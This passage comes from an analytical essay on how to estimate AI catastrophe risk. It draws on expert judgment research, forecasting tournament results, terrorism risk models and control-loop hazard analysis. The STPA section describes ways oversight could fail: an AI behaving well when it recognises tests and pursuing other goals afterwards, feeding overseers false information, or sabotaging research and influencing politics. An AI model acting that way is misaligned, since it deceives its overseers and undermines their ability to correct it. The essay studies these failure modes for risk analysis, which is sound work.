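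The Air Force did not respond publicly in 2008. The defence secretary had recently dismissed its two most senior leaders, which left it in a weak position to start a public dispute. Joint Forces Command closed in 2011, but the official joint view of EBO did not change. By January 2013, according to Correll, the Air Force was about to issue a new doctrine document on operations and planning that strongly supported an "effects-based approach to operations". The document described the approach as a way of thinking that required no particular strategy and allowed for the wholesale destruction of enemy forces where that served the purpose. The Air Force left out ONA and SoSA, the parts of the programme meant to supply a model of the enemy.

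## The case for experienced judgment, and its record

General Mattis wanted to replace EBO's diagrams with experienced commanders, practice at recognising patterns, and subordinates who understood the purpose of their orders. For AI, the equivalent would be to ask people who have worked with the technology for years how dangerous it is, and to accept an answer they cannot fully explain. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied when such answers deserve trust, and forecasters have been building a record on AI since 2021.

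### Skill that its owner cannot explain

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, summed up tacit judgment in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was recognising a face, since most people can pick out a friend in a crowd but cannot say how.

Polanyi argued that people still rely on knowledge they cannot put into words, even when they have tools to help them communicate it. The police can help a witness build a likeness from a stock of pictured noses and mouths, but the witness still has to match a remembered nose to a pictured one, and cannot say how. Expert elicitation for risk models resembles the police method. It can get a good deal out of an expert, but the answers still depend on a skill that nobody has written down.

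The psychologist Gary Klein studied this kind of skill by interviewing fire crew commanders, whom he expected to compare their options. According to *Expert Intuition*, a summary of a chapter by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Klein found instead that experienced commanders recognised the type of situation and knew what to do. In Klein's account, a commander then imagines carrying out the first plan that comes to mind, and changes it only if they foresee a problem.

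In one of Klein's best-known cases, a lieutenant's crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire, but it did not respond as it should have. He felt uneasy and ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he had not known about. The lieutenant credited a sixth sense, but Klein questioned him and drew out two cues: the living room had been too hot for a small kitchen fire, and too quiet.

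A fault tree for a kitchen fire would probably have left out the basement. The lieutenant did not need a correct diagram, because he could tell that the fire was not behaving as he expected. Someone who has worked with many AI models might likewise notice that a new one is behaving oddly before anyone can name the hazard. I think this is the best argument for experienced judgment about AI, but it only supports taking an expert's unease seriously. The lieutenant did not estimate the probability that the floor would collapse, and his story gives little reason to think he could have.

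Armed forces use such skill by stating a commander's intent, which gives the purpose of a task and leaves the method to the people carrying it out. Suppose a company has orders to hold a bridge so that the enemy cannot reinforce a town. If the enemy starts to ford the river upstream, the company can move to the ford without asking. A company told only to hold the bridge might stay there while the enemy crossed. Mattis valued this approach partly because it still works when headquarters lacks information.

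He described these principles as tested in combat, but he gave no count of how often commanders' judgments were right. The NATO officials who wrongly expected Milosevic to give in almost immediately were also experienced. To find out how good experienced judgment is, somebody has to record the judgments and compare them with something else.

### Simple formulas against experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl began this work in 1954 with a short book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared two ways of using the same kind of information to predict outcomes such as a student's grades or whether a prisoner would break parole. In the clinical method, a professional thinks about the case and forms an opinion. In the statistical method, a clerk puts the facts into a formula, which may simply add up points.

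By the 1990s, 136 studies had compared experts' predictions with those of formulas. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), found that the formula was almost always as good as the expert or better. Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. The formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis. According to *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, experts did better in no more than 5%.

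If those figures are right, the two methods performed similarly in about half of the studies or more. So the experts had some skill, but they cost far more than a formula and rarely did better. One common explanation is that people are good at collecting information and bad at combining it. Unlike a formula, they give the same fact different weights on different days.

Meehl made an important exception for rare facts that a formula leaves out. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, as he does nearly every week, anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Experts can take account of such facts, and an unprecedented technology might supply many of them. But the professionals in these studies could do the same, and they still seldom predicted better than the formulas, so either such facts were scarce or people saw exceptions where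 there were none.

Meehl's work is a good reason to distrust an expert's unaided overall impression, but a much weaker reason to trust an untested causal model of AI risk. Researchers could check the formulas in this research against thousands of known outcomes, and often used such outcomes to set the weights. A model of an AI catastrophe also combines its inputs mechanically, which should help with consistency, but there are no known outcomes for setting its weights or checking its predictions.

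### The conditions for trusting intuition

Klein admired experts, while Kahneman was known for documenting errors of judgment. They worked together to identify where they disagreed and found that they largely agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that an intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had a good opportunity to learn them, which takes long practice with prompt and clear feedback.

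The two conditions depend on each other. Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. For example, a roulette player gets instant feedback for years but learns nothing useful about the next spin.

This account reconciles Klein's results with Meehl's. A fire commander sees many fires and can tell within minutes how each one responds to water. *Expertise* observes that most fields in which simple formulas outperformed experts lacked one of the two conditions. Admissions officers seldom find out how rejected applicants would have done, and judges do not learn quickly whether a parole decision was a mistake.

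It also makes Mattis's position more exact. Kahneman and Klein describe warfare, like poker, as uncertain but regular, because good moves reliably improve the chances even when nobody can be sure of the result. An officer who has fought many small engagements may therefore have excellent intuitions about the next one. The same officer has less basis for judging whether a foreign leader will give in to bombing, because few officers see more than one or two such cases in a career, and the reasons for the outcome may stay unclear, as they did with Milosevic. Yet the officer can feel just as confident about that judgment.

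An AI catastrophe meets neither condition. None has happened, so no one has been able to learn the cues, and AI systems change so fast that cues learned from one generation may mislead people about the next.

Feedback is just as poor, because years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about the risk. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 1% a year and another at 0.01%, and we initially think each is equally likely to be right. After ten years without a catastrophe, the probability that the first expert is right has fallen only from 50% to about 47.5%. Both experts could reasonably feel that nothing had proved them wrong.

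Experts get much better feedback on some of the steps on the way to a catastrophe. People who try to break a model's safeguards learn within minutes whether an attempt has worked, and they make thousands of attempts. Specialists who respond to computer break-ins see how many intruders got past a given defence. Both groups' intuitions about those steps may well deserve trust, although a specialist who has only faced human attackers may misjudge a capable AI agent.

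### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to collect careful judgments about AI catastrophe was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other threats and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. They made their own forecasts, then argued in teams and revised them. Nobody could yet score a forecast for 2100, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

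According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely to cause one.

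Four months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap, though participants could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they run little risk of the embarrassment of being proved wrong. They found that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-run forecasts, but not short-run ones, and overestimated how worried the others were. This fits what Kahneman and Klein would predict about a question without feedback.

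The makeup of the two groups complicates the comparison. According to a passage from the tournament's report, quoted in the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. Part of the gap may therefore reflect who agreed to participate. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases, so their estimates may reflect general temperament as well as knowledge of AI.

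Skilled forecasters also disagree among themselves. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, estimated a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, assuming less advanced systems caused no catastrophe first. The superforecasters' 2.13% was for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, which a takeover might not do, but this difference in definition is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

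Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million when people answered in odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages. Regular forecasters and specialists probably have steadier views, but nobody had tested how much steadier. The same problem could affect risk models, because modellers ask experts for the same kind of number.

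### How the short-range forecasts turned out

The tournament also included shorter-term questions, and 38 of them had results by late 2025. The table below, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened in AI. The first three rows are benchmarks.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
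| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than there was, and the superforecasters were further off. The AI experts may have known more, or they may have been closer only because people tend to expect fast progress in their own field and AI did move fast. Experts on climate technology were also more optimistic than the superforecasters, and that made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50.

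Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But the typical individual forecaster did not beat either of two very simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, though not enough to show a clear advantage over extending the trend.

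This result fits Meehl's findings. However, the rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no change gets an excellent score on catastrophes every year until the first one happens, so a good score on such questions is no evidence of an ability to foresee disaster.

Other records show the same pattern on AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities matched events more closely, but the superforecasters kept guessing too low. So at least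 one group learned from a year's feedback, which is consistent with Kahneman and Klein's account.

Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected it to be too slow, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks a forecaster would have done pretty well by taking what those leaders expected within six months and allowing six to 18 months for it. These results weaken the case for discounting insiders because they have something to sell.

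The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI appears to have solved one of those in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of that happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had also expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. Most forecasters expected a lower score, but it had reached 94% by September.

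Todd attributes his errors to two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged the shape of the curve. On a steady exponential path, a score that has gone from 2% to 4% is likely to go from 10% to 20% in the same time, not from 10% to 12%. His forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

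These records contain fewer independent tests than they seem to. A dozen questions about benchmarks over the same 18 months nearly all depend on whether one trend continued. A forecaster who always said "faster" would have done well on most of them without special insight, but would have done badly on most if progress had stalled.

Better forecasting technique has not solved the problem either. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about politics and current events. Yet AI forecasters, like human ones, underestimate AI progress. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

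### Forecasting capabilities and forecasting catastrophe

All of these results concern what AI can do. No comparable record exists for judgments of whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and there are reasons to doubt that skill at predicting capabilities carries over. A benchmark score is one number on a trend, and forecasters can check their predictions within months. A catastrophe depends on capabilities, but also on whether somebody misuses the system or loses control of it, whether safeguards hold, and how governments and the public respond.

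The tournament allowed a partial test, because if accurate short-range forecasters had mostly given high estimates of long-run risk, or mostly low ones, that would have been some reason to favour their view. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-range accuracy and long-run estimates for every risk it examined. The most accurate quarter of participants held much the same range of views about 2100 as the least accurate quarter. This is consistent with *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), which had described the subject as one with slow feedback and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

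The superforecasters' mistakes about capabilities are still some reason to doubt their low estimates of risk, which depended partly on a belief that very powerful AI was far off. In a later survey, they said they would more than quadruple their estimates of extinction risk if artificial general intelligence, defined roughly as AI that could cheaply replace human labour, arrived by 2070. Four times 0.38% is about 1.5%, half of the experts' original figure. So even if the superforecasters completely changed their minds about the speed of AI, much of the disagreement might remain. The rest of it is about what happens once powerful AI exists, and neither group has a record of predicting that.

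Forecasters can also be wrong about AI's capabilities without being equally wrong about its consequences. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026, and they were right, although AI had become far more capable than they expected. Harm could lag behind capability in the same way, or it could come suddenly, since a few attackers can adopt a new tool much faster than an economy can.

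### Judging the whole or judging the parts

For AI, experienced judgment and models are only partly distinct, because experts supply most of the numbers in a risk model, as they did in SaferAI's Delphi study. Jackson and colleagues say the growing reliance on expert elicitation partly compensates for the limits of existing tests, which rarely reproduce a long attack against an opponent who reacts. Anyone who rejects an expert's overall estimate because it is subjective should be just as suspicious of fifty smaller estimates from the same expert. The remaining choice is whether to ask experts for one judgment of the whole risk or several judgments of its parts.

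Forecasters' direct answers can differ greatly from a model's output, even when the model uses some of their own forecasts. The superforecasters in the tournament gave a median probability of 3.75% that "transformative" AI, meaning AI that raised the world's output by more than 15% in a single year, would exist by 2070. They had also forecast several inputs to a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The model uses comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train such an AI, then uses hardware prices, the efficiency of algorithms and willingness to spend to estimate when a developer could afford it. With the superforecasters' figures for those last three inputs and Cotra's own estimate of the computation required, the model gave a probability of about 35%, more than nine times their direct answer.

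The superforecasters did not necessarily contradict themselves. They may have thought that Cotra's estimate of the computation required was too low, or that affordable computation would not be enough. The strict definition of "transformative" also mattered, since they gave a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence by the same year. But after this comparison, anyone who keeps the 3.75% estimate has to say which part of the model is wrong, and people can investigate that part. Some parts can also be tested sooner than the forecast itself. Within about a year of the tournament, the amount of computation a dollar could buy was already outside the superforecasters' 90% confidence range.

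Experiments give qualified support to decomposition, the splitting of a question into parts. Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong, in *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), reanalysed earlier experiments and ran new ones in which people estimated quantities with known answers. Some estimated the quantity directly, while others estimated several factors and multiplied them. Decomposition improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it. Otherwise it often made the estimates worse.

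Estimating a total from its factors can be more or less accurate than guessing it directly. Suppose the total is the product of five factors, and a typical guess at each is wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 4.7 (two to the power of the square root of five). That is better than direct guesses that are typically wrong by a factor of ten, but worse than direct guesses that are wrong by a factor of three. If all five guesses err in the same direction, which is likely when one optimist or pessimist makes them all, the product is wrong by a factor of 32.

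The risk of an AI catastrophe is extreme and uncertain, which favours splitting the estimate into factors. But people in the experiments could draw on everyday knowledge of the factors even if they had no idea of the total. Some factors in an AI risk model are as obscure as the total, and splitting does little good if nobody can estimate the factors either.

Splitting a question into parts can also change the answer without adding any knowledge. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, in *Support Theory* (1994), asked one group of students for the probability that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes. The average answer was 58%. Another group gave separate probabilities for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and their averages added to 73%. In a fault tree, where specific causes sit under an OR gate, an analyst who divides a branch more finely may therefore raise its total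 by bringing more possibilities to mind. Adding steps under an AND gate can instead make the total too low, because each step multiplies it by another number below one. Critics raise this worry about estimates with several stages, such as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI.

The parts are also harder to estimate than the questions most forecasters have practised on, because each step in a chain needs a conditional probability. Alexander reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them around late 2025. Specialists he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still worse at conditional questions than the top superforecasters.

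A conditional probability can mislead even when it is accurate. Attacks by people with an advanced AI model might succeed more often because skilled attackers are the first to obtain one. A risk model needs an estimate of how much the AI changes the same attacker's chance of success. The institute is studying this problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. Nobody can do that with a real attack, but the game should at least show whether forecasters can distinguish how often attackers with the AI succeed from how much the AI helps them.

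Kahneman and Klein's conditions are a better guide to how far to split a problem than any general rule. It makes sense to split it until it reaches questions on which someone has had feedback. People who test safeguards have had feedback on how often safeguards fail, and incident responders on how often intruders escape notice, so a modeller can ask them. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that finer detail was worth having where the evidence was poor, since it could make a result look more accurate than it was. For some steps, such as whether a government would shut down a valuable AI system in time, there may be nobody with relevant experience. An overall judgment has the same gap, but splitting the problem lets a modeller mark the step where it occurs.

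## Which AI risk pathways contain parties that adapt

Mattis exempted power grids and railways from his objection to prediction. Whether the objection applies to an AI risk model therefore depends on how much of the model describes systems like these and how much describes parties that adapt, as an enemy does.

Two distinctions from Davis help to sort these pathways. The first is whether a system is closed or can draw on outside resources, and the second is whether it has only programmed alternatives or can create new ones. These distinctions are independent, so they do not form a single scale from rigid to flexible. For example, a besieged garrison is closed but its commander can improvise, while a power company that imports electricity under a standing contract is open but follows a set programme.

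The main AI pathways compare as follows:

| Pathway | Outside resources | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Component failure, such as a filter that stops screening requests | None until engineers step in | None, or a programmed fallback |
| Misuse by people | Money, recruits, other AI models | Creative |
| An AI system that pursues its own aims | Depends on its access to networks, money and computers | Creative, within the limits of its abilities |
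| Competition between developers or states | Very large | Creative on every side |

A fault tree suits component failure because strengthening one filter doesn't make the one next to it more likely to crash. In the other pathways, someone or something may respond to a safeguard, so the probability of one step can depend on what the defender does about another.

Most pathways mix steps that involve adapting parties with steps that don't. A virus spreads according to its biology, but somebody has to decide to release it, and people change their behaviour once they hear of an outbreak. It is therefore more useful to classify each step than the whole pathway. The speed of adaptation also matters. If criminals need a year to change their methods, a modeller can ignore adaptation in a forecast for next month but not in one for the next five years. Deptula hoped to strike Iraq faster than it could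 adapt, but an AI system that pursues its own aims might act faster than the people overseeing it.

### What adaptation does to a safeguard

Suppose attackers can misuse an AI model by two routes, with success probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3. The developer adds a safeguard that cuts the first to 0.1. The benefit depends on how the attackers respond:

| Attackers' behaviour | Average success before | Average success after |
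|---|---|---|
| Attempts stay evenly split | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Attackers always take the better route | 0.40 | 0.30 |

A modeller who assumes an even split will expect the safeguard to cut the success rate by 43%. If attackers always take the better route, the safeguard cuts it by only 25%. Relying on past incidents may make the forecast worse. If attackers have always taken the better route, every recorded attempt used the first one, so a modeller relying on those records would predict a fall from 0.4 to 0.1 and have no data on the route attackers would switch to.

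Adaptation also affects which safeguards seem worth having. Suppose a second safeguard cuts the second route's chance of success to 0.1. If attackers split evenly between the routes, the first safeguard alone lowers their average chance of success by 0.15, the second alone by 0.10, and both by 0.25. If attackers always take the better route, the first alone lowers it by 0.10, the second alone by nothing, and both by 0.30. In the second case, a developer who tried the second safeguard alone would see no benefit and might drop it.

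Real attackers may adapt less well than this. Some may give up, and others may not know which route is better or may take months to learn the other one. If attempts fell from 100 to 60 a year after the first safeguard, and all 60 used the better remaining route, successes would fall from 40 to 18, a larger cut than the even split predicts. Ignoring adaptation can therefore make a safeguard look better or worse than it is.

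### The dispute over terrorism models

Terrorism analysts have already argued about whether event trees can represent an opponent who adapts. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security used an event tree to assess the risk of biological attacks. It assigned probabilities to terrorists' decisions as if they were random events, like equipment failures. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008) objected that these probabilities did not depend on how much damage an attack would do, although terrorists choose attacks for their damage. It advised the department not to base decisions on the model until the faults were corrected.

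Unlike Mattis, the National Academies committee wanted to keep modelling, but with the attacker's choice as an output of the calculation instead of an input. In one of its proposals, the defender chooses defences, the attacker observes them and picks the attack with the greatest expected damage, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever is already in place. A computer searches for the defences that make the attacker's best option least harmful. In the two-route example, this approach would give 0.3 without anyone having to estimate how attackers divide their attempts. The approach is deliberately pessimistic, since the committee reasoned that an attacker with some other aim would do less damage.

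Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended event trees in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They accepted that terrorists adapt, but proposed that analysts estimate the probability of an attack given current defences, then reassess it after each new defence. This lets analysts use what intelligence agencies know about actual terrorists, who may not always maximise damage.

Their argument works reasonably well for describing the present risk, but it is less helpful for choosing a safeguard, because the developer has to choose before anyone can observe the response and reassess. Ezell and colleagues also acknowledge that it is nearly impossible to tell whether an adversary knows about a defence and has adjusted to it. They suggest that analysts may do best to show decision-makers both the original and revised estimates.

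Attackers can also learn things that defenders do not know. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example in which an attacker chooses between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people if the defender had not prepared for it. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan or lightly for both. Preparing heavily cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, and preparing lightly cuts the deaths from either plan to 200,000.

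An ordinary analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B, so the defender should prepare heavily for B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 40% chance that the attacker learns it would not and switches to A. The attacker might also be able to research both plans, and would then choose A if both would work. The example implies these expected deaths:

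| Defence | Attacker cannot research the plans | Attacker can research B | Attacker can research both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

The defender's estimates of 30% and 60% are correct in all three cases, but they don't account for what the attacker will know when choosing. Brown and Cox argue that asking analysts to allow for this may be "worse than useless" if the attacker knows things the analysts do not. They recommend working out which attack probabilities are consistent with what the defender knows, then choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case loss. In this example, that is the light defence against both plans. The defender can choose it without knowing what the attacker can research, so a model can support a decision even when it cannot predict the opponent's choice.

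Brown and Cox also consider attackers who read the defender's analysis. If the attackers avoid the attacks ranked as most likely, because they expect the defender to be ready for them, their response makes the ranking wrong. If they instead pick whichever attack is ranked as most likely to succeed, even a random ranking will correctly predict their choice. Earthquakes don't respond to forecasts, but people who read a published AI risk model could respond in either of these ways, and so might an AI system.

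### Feedback loops and the ways to model them

In a standard Bayesian network, the probability of a whole situation is the product of the probabilities of its variables, each conditional on the variables that point to it. This requires an order in which every variable comes after its causes. No such order exists when attack and defence depend on each other. Suppose the attacker always takes the unguarded one of two routes, and the defender always guards the route under attack. Whichever route the attacker takes, the defender guards it and the attacker switches to the other, so no combination of attack and defence satisfies both rules, and the network has no answer to calculate.

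A modeller can remove the loop by making a separate copy of each variable for every month. February's defence then depends on January's attack, and March's attack depends on February's defence. Jackson and colleagues consider this feasible, but warn that it greatly increases the number of parameters and the uncertainty. Even a network of five variables grows to 60 over a year. Using the same response rule every month saves work, but it assumes that the opponent will keep following that rule, which in Davis's terms replaces a creative opponent with a programmed one.

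In game models, such as the one the National Academies committee proposed, the attacker works out the best reply to each defence, so the modeller does not need to fix a response rule. However, the attacker can choose only from the options the modeller has listed and has only the goals the modeller has supplied. Competition between developers is also hard to model because a game can have more than one stable outcome. If two developers would each be careful only if the other were, both might be careful or both careless, and the modeller may not be able to tell which from the structure of the game.

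Agent-based simulation gives each party rules of behaviour and runs their interactions many times. Davis recommended it for effects-based planning because it puts the decisions of commanders and leaders at the centre of the model. It can reveal consequences that the modeller did not foresee, such as a series of small cuts to safety that no developer wanted. But someone has to justify the rules, and a simulated attacker cannot use a method that the software cannot represent. For example, a simulation that included only telephones and radios could not have produced Van Riper's motorcycle couriers.

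Another remedy is to keep the model simple and rebuild it often, so that modellers can add a new method of attack soon after someone discovers it. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop feared that the field had too few resources to keep up. Rebuilding also cannot capture the moves and countermoves within a single attack, which may last for hours or weeks. Rebuilding suits ransomware because the first use of a new method usually does limited damage and leaves evidence behind, but it suits catastrophes much less well because people want to prevent the first one.

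For misuse, it seems best to combine a game model with red teaming, in which people play the attackers and try to win. The National Academies committee recommended red teaming as an inexpensive way to learn what planners have overlooked, but noted that it doesn't directly show how to divide a budget between defences. The players can find new routes of attack, and analysts can then use the model to compare defences against those routes. This combination works less well for an AI system that may be more inventive than the red team.

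### Looking for inadequate control

Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a matter of control rather than starting from the chain of events that leads to an accident. In her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a controller acts on a process, receives feedback about it, and uses the feedback to update its picture of what the process is doing. An accident happens when this loop fails to keep the process within safe limits, which is possible even if every component works as designed.

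The hazard analysis based on STAMP is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It has four steps:

1. Identify the losses to prevent and the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control loops, including who acts on what and what feedback they get.
3. Look for unsafe control actions. A controller may fail to act when necessary, act when it is unsafe to do so, act at the wrong time, or keep an action going for too long or too short a time.
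4. Work out what could cause each unsafe action, or prevent a safe one from taking effect.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) applies this approach to AI. It examines one simple loop, in which people oversee a working system that contains an AI, and tabulates ways control could fail. In several of these, the AI adapts. It might behave well during tests because it recognises them, then pursue other goals afterwards, or it might send its overseers false information, much as Hezbollah misled Israeli drones with decoy bunkers. Other failures come from the overseers, who may depend on the AI too much to switch it off, or may drop a precaution because nothing has gone wrong for a while.

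Barrett and colleagues applied their table to an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag bomb plots. Officers check samples of both flagged and unflagged chats. They identified several ways for this oversight to fail. For instance, officers might add a keyword that unexpectedly makes the agent worse at detecting threats, or put a faulty agent back into service, believing it was safe.

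Many rows of the table applied to the case, but this is weak evidence for the method because Barrett and colleagues wrote the table, chose the case and judged the fit themselves. They did not compare their framework with ones built on other methods, but they cite an earlier study by Simon Mylius, who found that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss.

However, this approach gives no probabilities. The table has columns for hazards, control actions and causes, but none for likelihood. In the two-route example, STPA would prompt the developer to ask how anyone would notice that attackers had switched routes, which a fault tree would not. But the developer could not use STPA to estimate whether attacks would now succeed 30% or 10% of the time. Nor could the developer use STPA alone to decide which of many possible failures to fix first, or whether the risk was below a threshold.

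In this first application, Barrett and colleagues also excluded many of the parties most able to adapt: malicious people, groups of interacting AI agents, and AI systems that improve themselves. They did not cover situations with no single controller, such as competition between states, and they left open whether the framework could apply to AI with general abilities that match or exceed those of humans. STPA may well be better than a fault tree at finding ways for an AI system to escape oversight, but this has yet to be shown for the hardest cases.

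*Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay by a former risk modeller at the UK government's AI Security Institute, takes its title from Leveson's book on STAMP and extends the control loops to company leaders, regulators, courts and the public. The essay argues that an AI system could "act back" on any level of the hierarchy that is supposed to control it, for example by influencing politics or sabotaging research, which a power station cannot do. Automation could also weaken oversight without any AI system intending it, because a company with fewer human researchers has fewer people who might report a problem.

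On this view, loss of control is often a series of breaches, each of which makes the next easier. AI could also strengthen oversight, for instance by helping regulators follow a fast-moving industry, and each improvement could make the next easier. To estimate which effect will be stronger, a modeller would need rules for how whole institutions respond to AI and to each other, and there is little evidence from which to derive them.

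### Planning an effect and estimating a risk

The comparison with effects-based operations has an important limit. A military plan succeeds only if a chosen effect occurs, such as a leader's decision to withdraw, whereas a risk analyst needs only a usable range for the chance of harm. The analyst may be able to estimate how many attacks will succeed without predicting the outcome of any single one, just as an insurer can forecast the number of car crashes.

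SaferAI's baseline for ransomware against smaller businesses is 2,000 attempts a year with a 6.4% success rate, which implies an average of 128 successes a year. If the attempts are independent and the rate stays the same, the number will be between about 106 and 150 in 19 years out of 20.

Adaptation can undermine both of those conditions. If a new AI tool doubled every group's success rate at once, there would be about 256 successes, far outside the range. Many attackers' choices partly cancel out when each tries something different, but not when they all adopt the same tool.

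Planning and estimating are also less distinct in practice. Davis expected a future president to tolerate some uncertainty about an operation but want bounds on it, and a regulator would want much the same from an AI risk model. A developer who uses a risk model to choose a safeguard is also planning an effect on people who may respond. Stable frequencies are therefore a better defence of estimates of the existing risk than of estimates of how much a new safeguard will reduce it.

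Events that have never happened have no observed frequency. A modeller can use frequencies for steps that recur, such as attempts to break a model's safeguards, but these may not narrow the estimate of the overall probability much. Suppose a catastrophe requires someone to attempt an attack, the safeguards to fail, and the authorities then to fail to contain the harm. The modeller puts the probability of an attempt in a given year at 0.05 to 0.2, and the probability that the safeguards fail at 0.3 to 0.4. The authorities have never faced such an attack, and experts' estimates of the chance that they would fail to contain the harm range from 0.001 to 0.5.

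Multiplying the low figures gives an annual risk of 0.000015, and multiplying the high ones gives 0.04, about 2,700 times as much. Knowing the exact chance that the safeguards fail would only narrow the range to a factor of 2,000, because most of the uncertainty comes from the step that nobody has observed. An analyst who accepted these inputs could say that the risk was below 5% a year, but not whether it was below 1 in 1,000.

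## How dependence and missing pathways change the calculated probability

Even that 5% ceiling holds only if no other route leads to the catastrophe and the experts' figures account for anything that makes several steps more likely at once. Modellers mostly admit that their work doesn't fully meet either condition, but they disagree with critics about how large the resulting errors are. The size of those errors varies greatly between kinds of calculation.

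### Steps that share a cause

A common cause is a single factor that makes several steps more likely at once. Take an attack with five steps, each with a probability of 0.5. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Now give the attackers an AI model that is equally likely to be very good at this work or nearly useless. If it is good, every step has a probability of 0.9, and if it is useless, every step has a probability of 0.1. Each step still averages 0.5, so an expert who looked at the steps one at a time would notice no difference. But the probability that the whole attack succeeds is now:

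(0.5 × 0.9⁵) + (0.5 × 0.1⁵) = 0.295

With the common cause, the chance that all five steps succeed is about 0.30, nearly ten times the figure for independent steps. Under an OR gate, assuming independence overstates the probability instead. The chance that at least one of the five steps succeeds is 0.97 if they are independent, but 0.70 with the common cause.

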